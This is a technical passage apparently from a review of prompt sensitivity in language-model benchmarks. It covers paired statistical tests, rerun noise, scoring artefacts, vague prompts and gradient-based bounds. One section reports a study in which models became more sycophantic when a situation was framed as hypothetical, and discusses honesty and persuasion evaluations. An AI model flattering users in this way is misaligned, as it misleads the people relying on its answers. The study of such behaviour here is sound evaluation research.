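A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With 500 questions, suppose b is 20 and c is 10, so that the first template is 2 points better. The statistic is 81 / 30, or 2.7, which is not significant. If b is 12 and c is 2, the first template is again 2 points better, but the statistic is 81 / 14, or 5.8, which is significant. The same difference in accuracy is stronger evidence when fewer questions changed in the opposite direction. (For counts as small as these, an exact binomial test is safer, and it leads to the same two conclusions.)

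Paired results also show how precise the difference in accuracy is. If D is that difference, d is the share of questions on which exactly one template succeeds, and n is the number of questions, the standard error of D is √((d − D²) / n). In the first case, d is 0.06 and the standard error is 1.1 points. If each template were tested on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

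Du and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a method for reducing rounding differences made a model less accurate on 600 maths problems. The model solved 34 problems only without the method and 30 only with it. The resulting test statistic of 0.14 gives no evidence that the method reduced accuracy.

Testing many pairs of templates can produce significant results by chance. Twelve templates form 66 pairs, so about three would appear significant at the 5 per cent level even if all the templates were equally good. Testing only the best and worst templates, chosen after seeing the results, is misleading for the same reason. The tester can avoid this by choosing the comparison in advance or by retesting the two templates on new questions.

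McNemar's test compares average accuracy, so it can miss changes that cancel out. In an experiment by Du and colleagues, switching the number format changed whether Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 19 of 100 maths problems. Nine were correct only in one format and ten only in the other, so accuracy differed by one point. If a rewording had produced those 19 changes, a tester might have called the model unstable despite the similar accuracy, but here the wording stayed the same.

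### Separating rewording from repetition

To find out whether individual answers depend on the wording, a tester has to compare two rates of disagreement. One is how often the results for two different wordings disagree, and the other is how often two runs of the same wording disagree. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another, the two rates are related in a simple way:

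disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within each wording = (p₁ − p₂)²

In the earlier example, the model answers B, the correct option, with probability 0.61 under P1 and 0.38 under P2. With random sampling at temperature 1, exactly one of two runs is correct 48 per cent of the time if both use P1, 47 per cent if both use P2, and 53 per cent if one uses each prompt. The difference in wording therefore adds only about 5 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.23 difference in probability. Someone who ran each prompt once and saw a change could easily attribute it to the wording, although repeating the same prompt would have changed the result almost as often.

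This calculation needs at least two independent runs of every wording. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages each rate over the questions before subtracting.

Chen and colleagues' audit shows why variation from rewording and variation from rerunning need to be measured the same way. They reran the original prompts and also tested four variants, including one with extra spaces removed and one with neutral labels around the request. According to their abstract, rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. But the rerunning figure is the standard deviation of the change in an average over 150 requests, while the rewording figure is for the change on a single request. Averages vary much less than single results, so the ratio would be large even if rewording had no effect.

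Their appendix also gives the figures for rerunning at the level of single requests, with a note that they are not comparable with the averages. For right-or-wrong results with nearly equal accuracies, the square of such a standard deviation is the share of results that changed. A standard deviation of 0.10, for example, means that 1 per cent changed. Converting both sets of figures in this way gives a fairer comparison:

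| Model | Results that changed between two runs of the same prompt | Results that changed between two rewordings (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Rewording still had a clear effect on the small Llama model and a moderate one on Gemini, but it changed no more results than rerunning did for the larger Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B. These percentages represent few requests, since 2.7 per cent of 150 is four. Chen and colleagues advise evaluators to spend their budget on rewordings because reruns add little information. But evaluators need the reruns to see that rewording had no visible effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

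In other cases, rewording a prompt clearly changes the output more than rerunning it does. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models choose 20 genes from the same experimental data, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models, the two lists had almost no genes in common even when each prompt gave very similar lists each time it was run, so repeating only one prompt would have made the results look reliable.

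### Estimating accuracy over many templates with PromptEval

Running many templates on a full benchmark takes a lot of compute, since 100 templates and 1,000 questions make 100,000 prompts. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo et al., 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that runs the model on only some of these combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

The method builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test questions. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes its simplest form for language models, in which each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In the usual notation, the probability of a correct answer is

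p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

PromptEval tests one model at a time and gives each template its own θ. If a template has a θ of 1, the model answers a question of difficulty b = 0 correctly with probability 0.73, and one of difficulty b = 2 with probability 0.27. PromptEval estimates θ and b from the answers collected so far. Because templates share questions, every template a question appeared with provides information about its difficulty.

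The method then estimates the accuracy of each of the 100 templates by combining its observed results with the predicted probabilities for the missing ones. From these estimates, the tester can find the median or the fifth percentile, the accuracy that 95 per cent of templates exceed. Unlike the spread, these percentiles do not keep growing as the tester adds templates. Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates of such percentiles for 100 templates on MMLU after running only 2 per cent of all combinations, as many as it takes to evaluate two templates in full.

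In its simplest form, PromptEval's model has a single θ per template, so a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. It can't represent a case where one template works better for history questions and another for arithmetic. The resulting errors may partly cancel in the average accuracy, but they make predictions for individual questions unreliable. PromptEval is therefore useful for estimating the range of benchmark results, but finding unstable questions still requires running them.

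### Experiments from 2022 to 2025

The best-known results on prompt sensitivity come from models that developers have since replaced. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues changed only the order of the solved examples in few-shot prompts. Depending on the order, the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on text classification could range from nearly the best known at the time to the level of random guessing. Larger models were affected too, and an order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

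Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The largest spread they found was 76 accuracy points, for Llama-2-13B. Sampling error could not plausibly produce a gap that large on a benchmark of normal size. But because they searched many tasks and formats to find it, it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity.

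In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions, collecting about 6.5 million responses. Rewording the instructions changed both the models' accuracies and their ranking. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a summary statistic that suits the purpose. A developer who can tune the prompt for one application may care about the best score, while someone comparing models for general use may prefer the average over many paraphrases.

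Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question has a similar effect. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) found that this substantially changed which answers models chose. A tester can measure the effect by showing each option under each letter equally often, which also separates a preference for a letter from knowledge of the answer.

These experiments mostly varied one feature at a time. DOVE, a dataset that Habba and colleagues released in 2025, combines changes to the instruction, separators, option labels and other features to produce thousands of versions of each question. It contains more than 250 million prompt variants with the models' outputs. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, as in the experiments with POSIX and PSS. Some questions remained hard in every version. Researchers can use such a dataset to check whether two changes that are harmless separately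 cause errors together, though part of any effect may come from how the answers are scored.

### A test with 132,000 prompts

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent tests of open-ended requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and calculation. Qwen-Plus answered the originals and the variants, 132,000 prompts in all, and Grok 4 Fast scored the replies from 1 to 100.

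For each instruction, Xie and colleagues computed the average score of the eleven replies and the standard deviation. The two were closely related:

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The relation explains 70 per cent of the variance in the averages. Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law of prompt performance stability and conclude that prompts with better results are also more robust. Scaling laws in machine learning usually describe the effect of a model's size or training data, but this relation compares different instructions given to one model, so it does not show whether larger models are less sensitive.

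When most replies are good, the arithmetic also produces a negative relation between the average score and the standard deviation. If all eleven replies score 90, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them drops to 40, the average falls to 85.5 and the standard deviation rises to 15. A single poor reply moves both figures in the direction the law predicts, whatever made the reply poor.

Several variants also did more than reword the instruction. Two of every ten surrounded it with irrelevant facts or stories, and two made it vaguer with words such as "roughly". The judge compared every reply with the original instruction, so a reply that correctly followed a vaguer variant could lose points. Xie and colleagues also told the judge to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences, so eleven replies to the same prompt would probably have received eleven different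 scores. The paper reports no baseline of repeated replies to one prompt, so even with a large sample, its standard deviations mix the effect of wording with random decoding and variation in the judge's scoring.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Programs that use a model to fill in surveys or screen policies often accept only a few fixed answers. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested this use in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* by giving five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" under settings meant to remove randomness.

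DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B varied more with the wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also highly consistent, though its judgements differed more often from those of the other models. A model can therefore be stable without agreeing with the others, and opinion questions have no answer key to show which model is right.

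Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences mainly to alignment methods (how developers train a model to behave as intended) and to how the model's reasoning is designed, more than to size alone. This can only be a suggestion, because they compared just five models from different developers. The models also differ in age, training data and, presumably, size, and any of these could explain the order.

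### Alignment evaluations on 14 models

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it is honest. In mid-2026, a small team tested how much the results of these evaluations depend on the wording of the prompt. They used MASK, which measures honesty; APE, which measures whether a model tries to persuade people; and their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. They had GPT-4o-mini write 26 variants of the prompts, with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone and framing.

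The design included the baseline that the 132,000-prompt test lacked. Each of the 14 models answered the original prompts 20 times and every variant four times, so the team could compare the effect of a rewording with the variation between repeats. The repeats limited the study to two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy.

Most effects were inconsistent. A rewording that raised one model's score lowered another's, and effects seen in one evaluation did not appear in the next. The team expected changes in tone and framing to matter more than typos, and more capable models to react less, but found no clear support for either. In the sycophancy test, however, nearly all the models' scores changed more after a rewording than between repeats of the same prompt. The other two evaluations showed weaker signs of this pattern.

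The small number of runs explains some of the inconsistency. In MASK and APE, the judge classified each reply as one of two outcomes. If a model shows the behaviour half the time, the difference between 20 runs of a prompt and 4 runs of its variant has a standard error of 27 percentage points, so a shift on a single prompt would have to exceed about 50 points to be significant. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, where they could move in only one direction. The results therefore don't rule out moderate effects of wording on alignment evaluations.

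Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. But the correlation with capability depended largely on a few older Llama models, and it came from one of many combinations of prompt variant and evaluation, some of which would stand out by chance. Answering a hypothetical question is also arguably a different task from answering a real one, so the models' reaction may not be prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

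### Larger, more capable and reasoning models

Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to wording in these experiments. Size had no consistent effect on POSIX scores or on how much synonyms hurt performance. In Chen and colleagues' audit, rewording changed fewer results for Llama 3.3 70B than for Llama 3.1 8B, but repetition changed more. Llama 3 70B was among the less stable models in Alhetelah and Ahmad's test, although its instruction-tuned version had ranked as the most stable of eight open models on PSS. The ranking of models thus depends on the task, the kind of rewording and the measure.

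A model that performs well on average can still do badly with some wordings. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises work by Cao and colleagues, who tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on several versions of each request. Even the stronger models did much worse with the least favourable version, and it was often impossible to predict which version that would be.

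For recent commercial models, the measured effects of rewording range from negligible to considerable. Romanou and colleagues' paraphrases barely affected Claude Opus 4.5 but clearly lowered the score of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Repeated runs of GPT-5 can be fairly stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, and about 96 per cent of the test cases it generated were valid each time. These runs measure the noise on only one task and don't show how GPT-5 reacts to other wordings.

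The evidence on how reasoning affects prompt sensitivity is mixed. DeepSeek Reasoner was one of the two most stable models on opinion questions. But in Chen and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reasoned before answering, had the highest share of results that changed with the wording. Neither experiment isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. A better test would run one model with reasoning switched on and off, using the same prompt variants and repeating each several times.

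A tester who runs each wording once is more likely to mistake noise for prompt sensitivity in a reasoning model than in an instruction-tuned one. When Du and colleagues changed the number format, reasoning models gave identical replies 10 to 15 percentage points less often than instruction-tuned models of the same size. Reasoning models' long replies contain more points where two tokens have nearly equal scores.

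Two findings are more consistent across studies than any effect of model size. Solved examples in the prompt usually reduce sensitivity, although Sclar and colleagues found that adding more did not eliminate it. The best template also often differs between models, so one chosen on a small model may not suit a larger one.

High accuracy on an easy benchmark can also make more capable models appear stable, because few of their results can change. Comparing two models on questions where they have similar accuracy would remove much of this advantage.

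## Checking whether the scoring or a vague prompt produced the effect

A benchmark result depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. A rewording can change the score without changing the model's answer, because the new reply takes a form that the rule doesn't recognise. If a prompt is too vague about what kind of reply the tester wants, the model may write something that no simple rule can score. Both effects can recur in every rerun, so comparing rewordings with repeated runs doesn't expose them.

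### How a right answer gets a wrong mark

Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the listed options, usually their letters, immediately after the prompt. This works well if the prompt ends with "Answer:". But suppose a template requires the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format puts nearly all its probability on "I". The letters A and B might get 0.0006 and 0.0003, with A ahead partly because the word "A" can also begin a sentence. The scorer records A, although the model would have written "I have chosen option B".

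The same problem inflates the log-probability shift. Let M be the total probability of all the listed options, and s the correct option's share of that total. The correct option's probability is M × s, so its shift has two parts:

Δ = (change in log M) + (change in log s)

Suppose the four letters have a total probability of 0.90 under a template that ends with "Answer:" and 0.02 under one without that cue, while each letter's share of the total stays the same, with B's at 0.61. B's log probability falls by 3.8, entirely because the total fell. The model would begin its reply differently, but the letters' probabilities relative to each other haven't changed. Some of the shifts that Liu and Chu measured may have the same cause.

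A single space before the answer letter can change a model's score. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. Software looks up token 35 if the prompt ends with a space and token 423 if it ends at the colon. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the letter included its space, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 61.5 to 63.9 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first under one convention and Qwen 2.5 72B under the other. The largest gain, on a different benchmark, was over 11 per cent.

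Rules for scoring written replies cause other errors. A common measure of word overlap gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the answer key has "50 years". A program that accepts a reply only if it contains exactly one option letter would reject "B. A string can be joined to another", because it would count the word "A" as a second option letter.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, measured how much first-token scoring adds to apparent prompt sensitivity. They told four small models, all now old, to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter with the answer each model wrote. They also added typos and reordered the options, and computed the entropy of the answers in bits, where 0 means the answer never changed.

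| Model | Most probable letter differs from written answer | Entropy after typos, letter / written | Entropy after reordering, letter / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

Written answers were steadier than answers read from letter probabilities only for the three models where the two often disagreed. For Mistral, which usually began with the letter as instructed, the scoring method made almost no difference. Written answers still changed in every model, so scoring explains only part of the sensitivity. *My Answer is C* (2024) also reports that first-token scoring misrepresents written answers and is more sensitive to the prompt's format. It warns against the method especially for sensitive topics,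 where a model may refuse to choose.

### Twelve templates under two scoring methods

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models by log-likelihood. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and had it judge whether the two answers matched.

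The two scoring methods differed most for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged across the templates from 0.25, which is chance level for four-option questions, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Comparing letters at the first position is likely to fail on five of the 12 templates, because they ask for the answer inside a phrase such as "The answer is [choice]".

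Hua and colleagues state that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17 across the 12 templates, but that gap is inconsistent with the standard deviation they report. The standard deviation of 12 results with a given gap between best and worst is smallest when the other ten lie exactly halfway between them, and it then equals the gap divided by √24. A gap of 0.17 therefore requires a standard deviation of at least 0.035, seven times the reported one. The paper also gives deviations of 0.0046 and 0.0048 for this model under two different judges, so the error is probably in the gap, and 0.017 would fit.

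The models' ranking also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically, and averaged it over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
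| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures, since they cover the same models. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are stronger. On ARC-Challenge, which shows the largest improvement of the three benchmarks, they scored 0.94 to 0.96 and the open models 0.83 to 0.90, so the two groups rarely swap places. With four models, swapping two models ranked next to each other gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.50 on GPQA means the order still changed considerably between templates.

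A judge isn't always necessary. For MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two are equivalent. The rank correlation was 0.96 whether they used this program or the judge. A scoring rule can be strict about content as long as it accepts different ways of writing the same answer.

Two further tests support their argument. The standard deviation of Llama-2 7B Chat, an older model, fell from 0.141 to 0.018 when the judge scored its replies, so recent models aren't the only steady ones. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results for six of the seven models on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own replies and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. If both judges scored the same replies, most of the variation in Gemini's self-judged results came from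 its judging.

The 12 templates change the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of answer, but never reword the question itself. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, most templates only add a line of encouragement before the question. The results therefore don't show how synonyms or a new sentence structure in the question would affect the models.

### Stable averages and unstable questions

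Hua and colleagues also had three students mark by hand the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on most benchmarks, but less closely on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The table gives the share of questions the model got right under every template or wrong under every template.

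| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

They conclude from these figures that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Yet the result changed at least once on about 80 of the 300 questions, including 24 of the 50 from GPQA. Average accuracy can hide these changes. Gemma-2's accuracy on the full ARC-Challenge benchmark had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, but its result changed on 7 of the 50 sampled questions, so the gains and losses must largely have cancelled out.

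These figures don't prove strong sensitivity either. Requiring all 12 replies to agree is a demanding standard. If each reply independently had a 2.6 per cent chance of departing from the usual result, 27 per cent of questions would fail. Hua and colleagues report no repeated runs with the same template, so rounding differences may account for some of the changes, particularly in MATH, where replies tend to be long.

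A judge that sees only finished answers cannot detect shifts in next-token scores that leave the reply unchanged. A program that reads label probabilities directly acts on them, so for that program the instability under log-likelihood scoring is not an artefact. Hua and colleagues' conclusion applies to people who read the replies and to benchmarks meant to represent those readers.

### Prompts that leave the task open

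In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) investigate the prompt as a possible cause of the sensitivity. Many studies of prompt sensitivity use minimal prompts without instructions, modelled on those for GPT-3. For example, a prompt might be a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". A model could reasonably continue with "a delight", which is clearly positive but is neither of the labels, "positive" or "negative".

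The researchers compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts for each of three tasks: judging film reviews (SST2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and answering MMLU questions. The instruction prompts stated the task and, in nearly every case, the permitted answers. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B. They scored each model both by the probabilities of the labels and by searching its written replies for exactly one label.

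The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored by label probabilities, averaged 43.6 per cent accuracy on MMLU with minimal prompts and 57.0 per cent with instruction prompts. The standard deviation across the ten prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 69.2 to 85.4 per cent and the standard deviation fell from 7.3 points to 4.3.

Instructions didn't always help. For the base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B on film reviews, they lowered accuracy from 82.6 to 77.6 per cent and raised the deviation from 5.1 to 11.9. They also lowered the accuracy of all three base models on news topics. Pecher and colleagues suggest the dataset and the models may be the cause.

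The two sets of MMLU prompts also end differently, which could explain part of the result. All ten instruction prompts end with "Answer:", but only two of the minimal ones do. Others end with "I think it is", "Everything points to" or just the question. The instruction prompts are thus more alike right before the position where the scorer reads the letter. Giving every minimal prompt the same ending would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the ending. A shared ending can't be enough by itself to keep results consistent, since the film-review instructions also share one and LLaMA-3.2's results still varied widely.

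### What very small label probabilities mean

With minimal prompts, the labels often had almost no probability. Pecher and colleagues' table calls these values logits, but they are probabilities, computed with the softmax function. Adding them up for the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B gives the total probability of all the labels, averaged over the prompts:

| Task | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
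|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.025 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| News topics | 0.0006 | 0.32 |

The order of tiny label probabilities can be informative, because a label with a probability of 0.00025 is five times as likely as one with 0.00005, the same ratio as between 0.5 and 0.1. Pecher and colleagues argue that decisions based on such small values are more or less random, but their own results for news topics contradict this as a general rule. Even the minimal prompts with below-average label probabilities led to 65.9 per cent correct answers, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four topics. The instruction prompts gave the labels about 600 times as much probability in total, but accuracy was lower, at 62.9 per cent. Tiny label probabilities do show that the model would rarely write any of the labels as its next word.

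Label probability was a useful guide to a prompt's quality within one format. In every combination of model, task and format, prompts with above-average label probabilities had higher average accuracy than the rest. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.53 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.34 for LLaMA-2. A tester without an answer key could use label probability to discard weak prompts, but the news results show that it can be misleading for comparing minimal prompts with instructions.

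### Whether the model has the answer before it fails to write it

Pecher and colleagues then tested whether the correct label can be recovered from the hidden states, even when the model's output is wrong. They used linear probes, which classify an input using a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They trained a probe for each layer on labelled examples and measured its accuracy on new ones.

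In the middle layers, the probes performed well with both kinds of prompt, and only slightly worse than when the prompt included solved examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell to near chance in the last layers. For LLaMA-2, accuracy fell earlier, and on MMLU it was near chance throughout. The researchers conclude that the models can solve the task internally and that vague prompts reduce accuracy mainly in the final layers.

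The middle-layer result supports the first half of that conclusion, with some limits. A probe is trained on correct labels that the model never receives, so it can show that a layer contains information but not that the model uses it. Instruction prompts also gave significantly better probe results for LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU, so the prompt affects more than the end of the network.

The drop in the last layers is harder to explain as a loss of information. Apart from a rescaling step, the model computes its logits as weighted sums of the last hidden state. With instruction prompts, LLaMA-3.1 chose the right film-review label 85 per cent of the time on average, so some linear classifier on that state must do equally well. If the trained probe did no better than guessing there, its training probably failed to find that classifier.

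### Remedies for vague prompts

The researchers compared several remedies. One added two solved examples per label. Another, calibration, corrected the label probabilities for a model's general preference for certain labels. A third appended a row of placeholder tokens to the prompt, and a fourth used the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The table gives average accuracy on MMLU for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets.

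| Remedy | Minimal prompts, label probabilities | Instruction prompts, label probabilities | Minimal prompts, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 (20.7) | 68.9 (0.7) | 39.2 (16.5) |
| Solved examples | 66.7 (2.4) | 69.4 (0.2) | 63.9 (3.9) |
| Calibration | 52.0 (19.9) | 68.9 (0.7) | 39.2 (16.5) |
| Placeholder tokens | 40.8 (14.9) | 50.7 (5.7) | 39.2 (16.5) |
| Chat template | 47.8 (19.9) | 63.5 (1.2) | 68.6 (1.8) |

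Solved examples made the minimal prompts almost as good as the instructions, while calibration did very little here. Across all models and tasks, Pecher and colleagues found calibration somewhat less helpful and less consistent than examples, and combining the two added little. Placeholder tokens often lowered accuracy.

The chat-template row separates the effect of the scoring method from that of vague prompts. With the same model and the same minimal prompts, scoring by label probabilities gave an accuracy of 47.8 per cent with a deviation of 19.9, while scoring by written answers gave 68.6 per cent with a deviation of 1.8. The prompts were equally vague in both cases, so the scoring method must account for the difference. On film reviews, however, written answers to minimal prompts were only 25.6 per cent accurate, even with the chat template. Those prompts never mention the labels, so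 nothing in them steers the model towards those exact words.

Adding solved examples to the instruction prompts for film reviews and news topics changed the base models' average label probabilities by less than 0.0005. This looks doubtful, because several extra examples would normally change the scores much more, as they did on MMLU. The examples may not have reached the models in those runs. If so, the results can't show whether examples help a prompt that already has clear instructions.

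Outside classification, a prompt can leave out much more than the list of labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met unstated requirements 41.1 per cent of the time. Prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or prompt, and accuracy sometimes dropped by more than 20 per cent. But stating every requirement didn't consistently help, because models follow long lists of instructions imperfectly and requirements can conflict. Many users write vague prompts, so a tester who wants to know what those users experience should keep some vague prompts in the test and report their results separately.

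### An order of checks

A tester who finds that accuracy varies with the wording can look for these causes in the following order, starting with the checks that take the least work.

1. **Read the replies.** Take some questions marked right under the best template and wrong under the worst, and read both replies. If the second reply is also correct, the scoring rule is at fault. If the test used log-likelihood scoring, there are no replies yet, so the tester has to let the model write them.
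2. **Add up the option probabilities.** If the total differs greatly between templates, split the log-probability shift into its two parts and report both. Check also whether the software looks up the letter with or without its space, and use the same convention throughout.
3. **Score the same replies again.** Use a rule that recognises equivalent answers, or a judge. This needs no new runs of the tested model. If the variation disappears, it came from the first scoring method.
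4. **Check the judge.** Compare its verdicts with human marks on a sample from every template, and try a second judge and a reworded judging prompt. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that models used to extract answers from replies also make systematic errors, and Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, offer a benchmark for judges' own prompt sensitivity.
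5. **Make the task explicit.** State the task, the permitted answers and the form of the reply in every variant, give all variants the same ending, and run them again. If the variation shrinks, the earlier prompts were too vague or their endings too different. Adding the instruction and the shared ending one at a time shows which of them mattered.
6. **Compare single questions.** Count how many results still change between wordings, and subtract the changes between repeated runs of the same wording. A stable average can't replace this step, as the GPQA sample shows.

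Someone studying the next-token scores themselves can skip the third and fourth checks, because no judge evaluates those scores. The second and fifth checks then matter most.

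## Estimating the shift from hidden states with a first-order expansion

A log-probability shift that remains after these checks comes from the model's computation. Liu and Chu try to explain it by treating the model as a smooth function of its hidden states, so that a change in the hidden states predicts a change in the log probability. The prediction is accurate for small enough changes. But rewording a prompt can change the hidden states a lot, and most of the paper's conclusions depend on how accurate the prediction is for these larger changes.

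### From a change in the hidden state to a shift

The derivation splits the model at some layer. The part before the split turns the prompt into a hidden state h, and the part after it turns h into f(h), the log probability of a chosen next token y. If the prompts p0 and p1 produce the hidden states h0 and h1, the shift is Δ = f(h1) − f(h0).

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f near h0 by a straight line:

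f(h1) = f(h0) + g · (h1 − h0) + remainder

Here g is the gradient of f at h0, with one entry for each number in the hidden state. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The remainder shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between h0 and h1, so halving the distance cuts it to about a quarter. Liu and Chu drop the remainder because, they argue, prompts with the same meaning lie close together. This leaves

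Δ ≈ g · (h1 − h0)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. With ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v,

|g · (h1 − h0)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h1 − h0‖

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the estimate, and it bounds the shift itself only as far as the estimate is accurate. Liu and Chu nevertheless use it as an upper bound on the shift.

The bound also assumes that the hidden state moves in the direction of the gradient. A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, and the bound sets that cosine to 1. Hidden states in Llama3.2-3B have 3,072 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/55 in magnitude. If rewordings moved the hidden state in directions unrelated to the gradient, the bound would typically be about 55 times the size of the estimate.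 Real changes are not random, so this figure only indicates how loose the bound could be.

After the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. Let w_j be the row of weights that produces token j's logit. Leaving aside the rescaling step before the logits, differentiating the formula for the log probability gives

g = w_y − Σ_j p(j) w_j

The gradient is w_y, the row for token y, minus the average of all rows weighted by their tokens' probabilities. When y has nearly all the probability, this average is almost equal to w_y, so the gradient is close to zero.

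An earlier paper, *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023), used gradient-based scores to show how different prompts change how relevant each input token is to the output.

### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The row for y is (1, 0) and the row for the other token is (0, 0), so the logits are h₁ and 0. The probability of y is then exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + 1), which is the logistic function σ(h₁), and its log probability is log σ(h₁).

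At h = (1, 0), y has a probability of 0.731 and a log probability of −0.313. The gradient is (1, 0) − 0.731 × (1, 0) = (0.269, 0). The table shows what happens when the hidden state moves from this point.

| Move | Estimate | Bound | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| (−3, 0) | −0.81 | 0.81 | −1.81 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −0.0269 | 0.0269 | −0.0279 |

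The first three moves have the same length and therefore the same bound. Moving by (0, 3) doesn't change the log probability, because neither logit depends on h₂. Moving by (−3, 0) lowers it by more than twice the bound, because the gradient grows from 0.269 to 0.881 during the move. Even the move of 0.1 changes the log probability by slightly more than its bound. The bound can therefore be far too high or, for large moves, far too low.

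The bound also depends on which prompt counts as the original. Going from (−2, 0) back to (1, 0) covers the same distance and reverses the shift, but the gradient at the new starting point gives a bound of 2.64.

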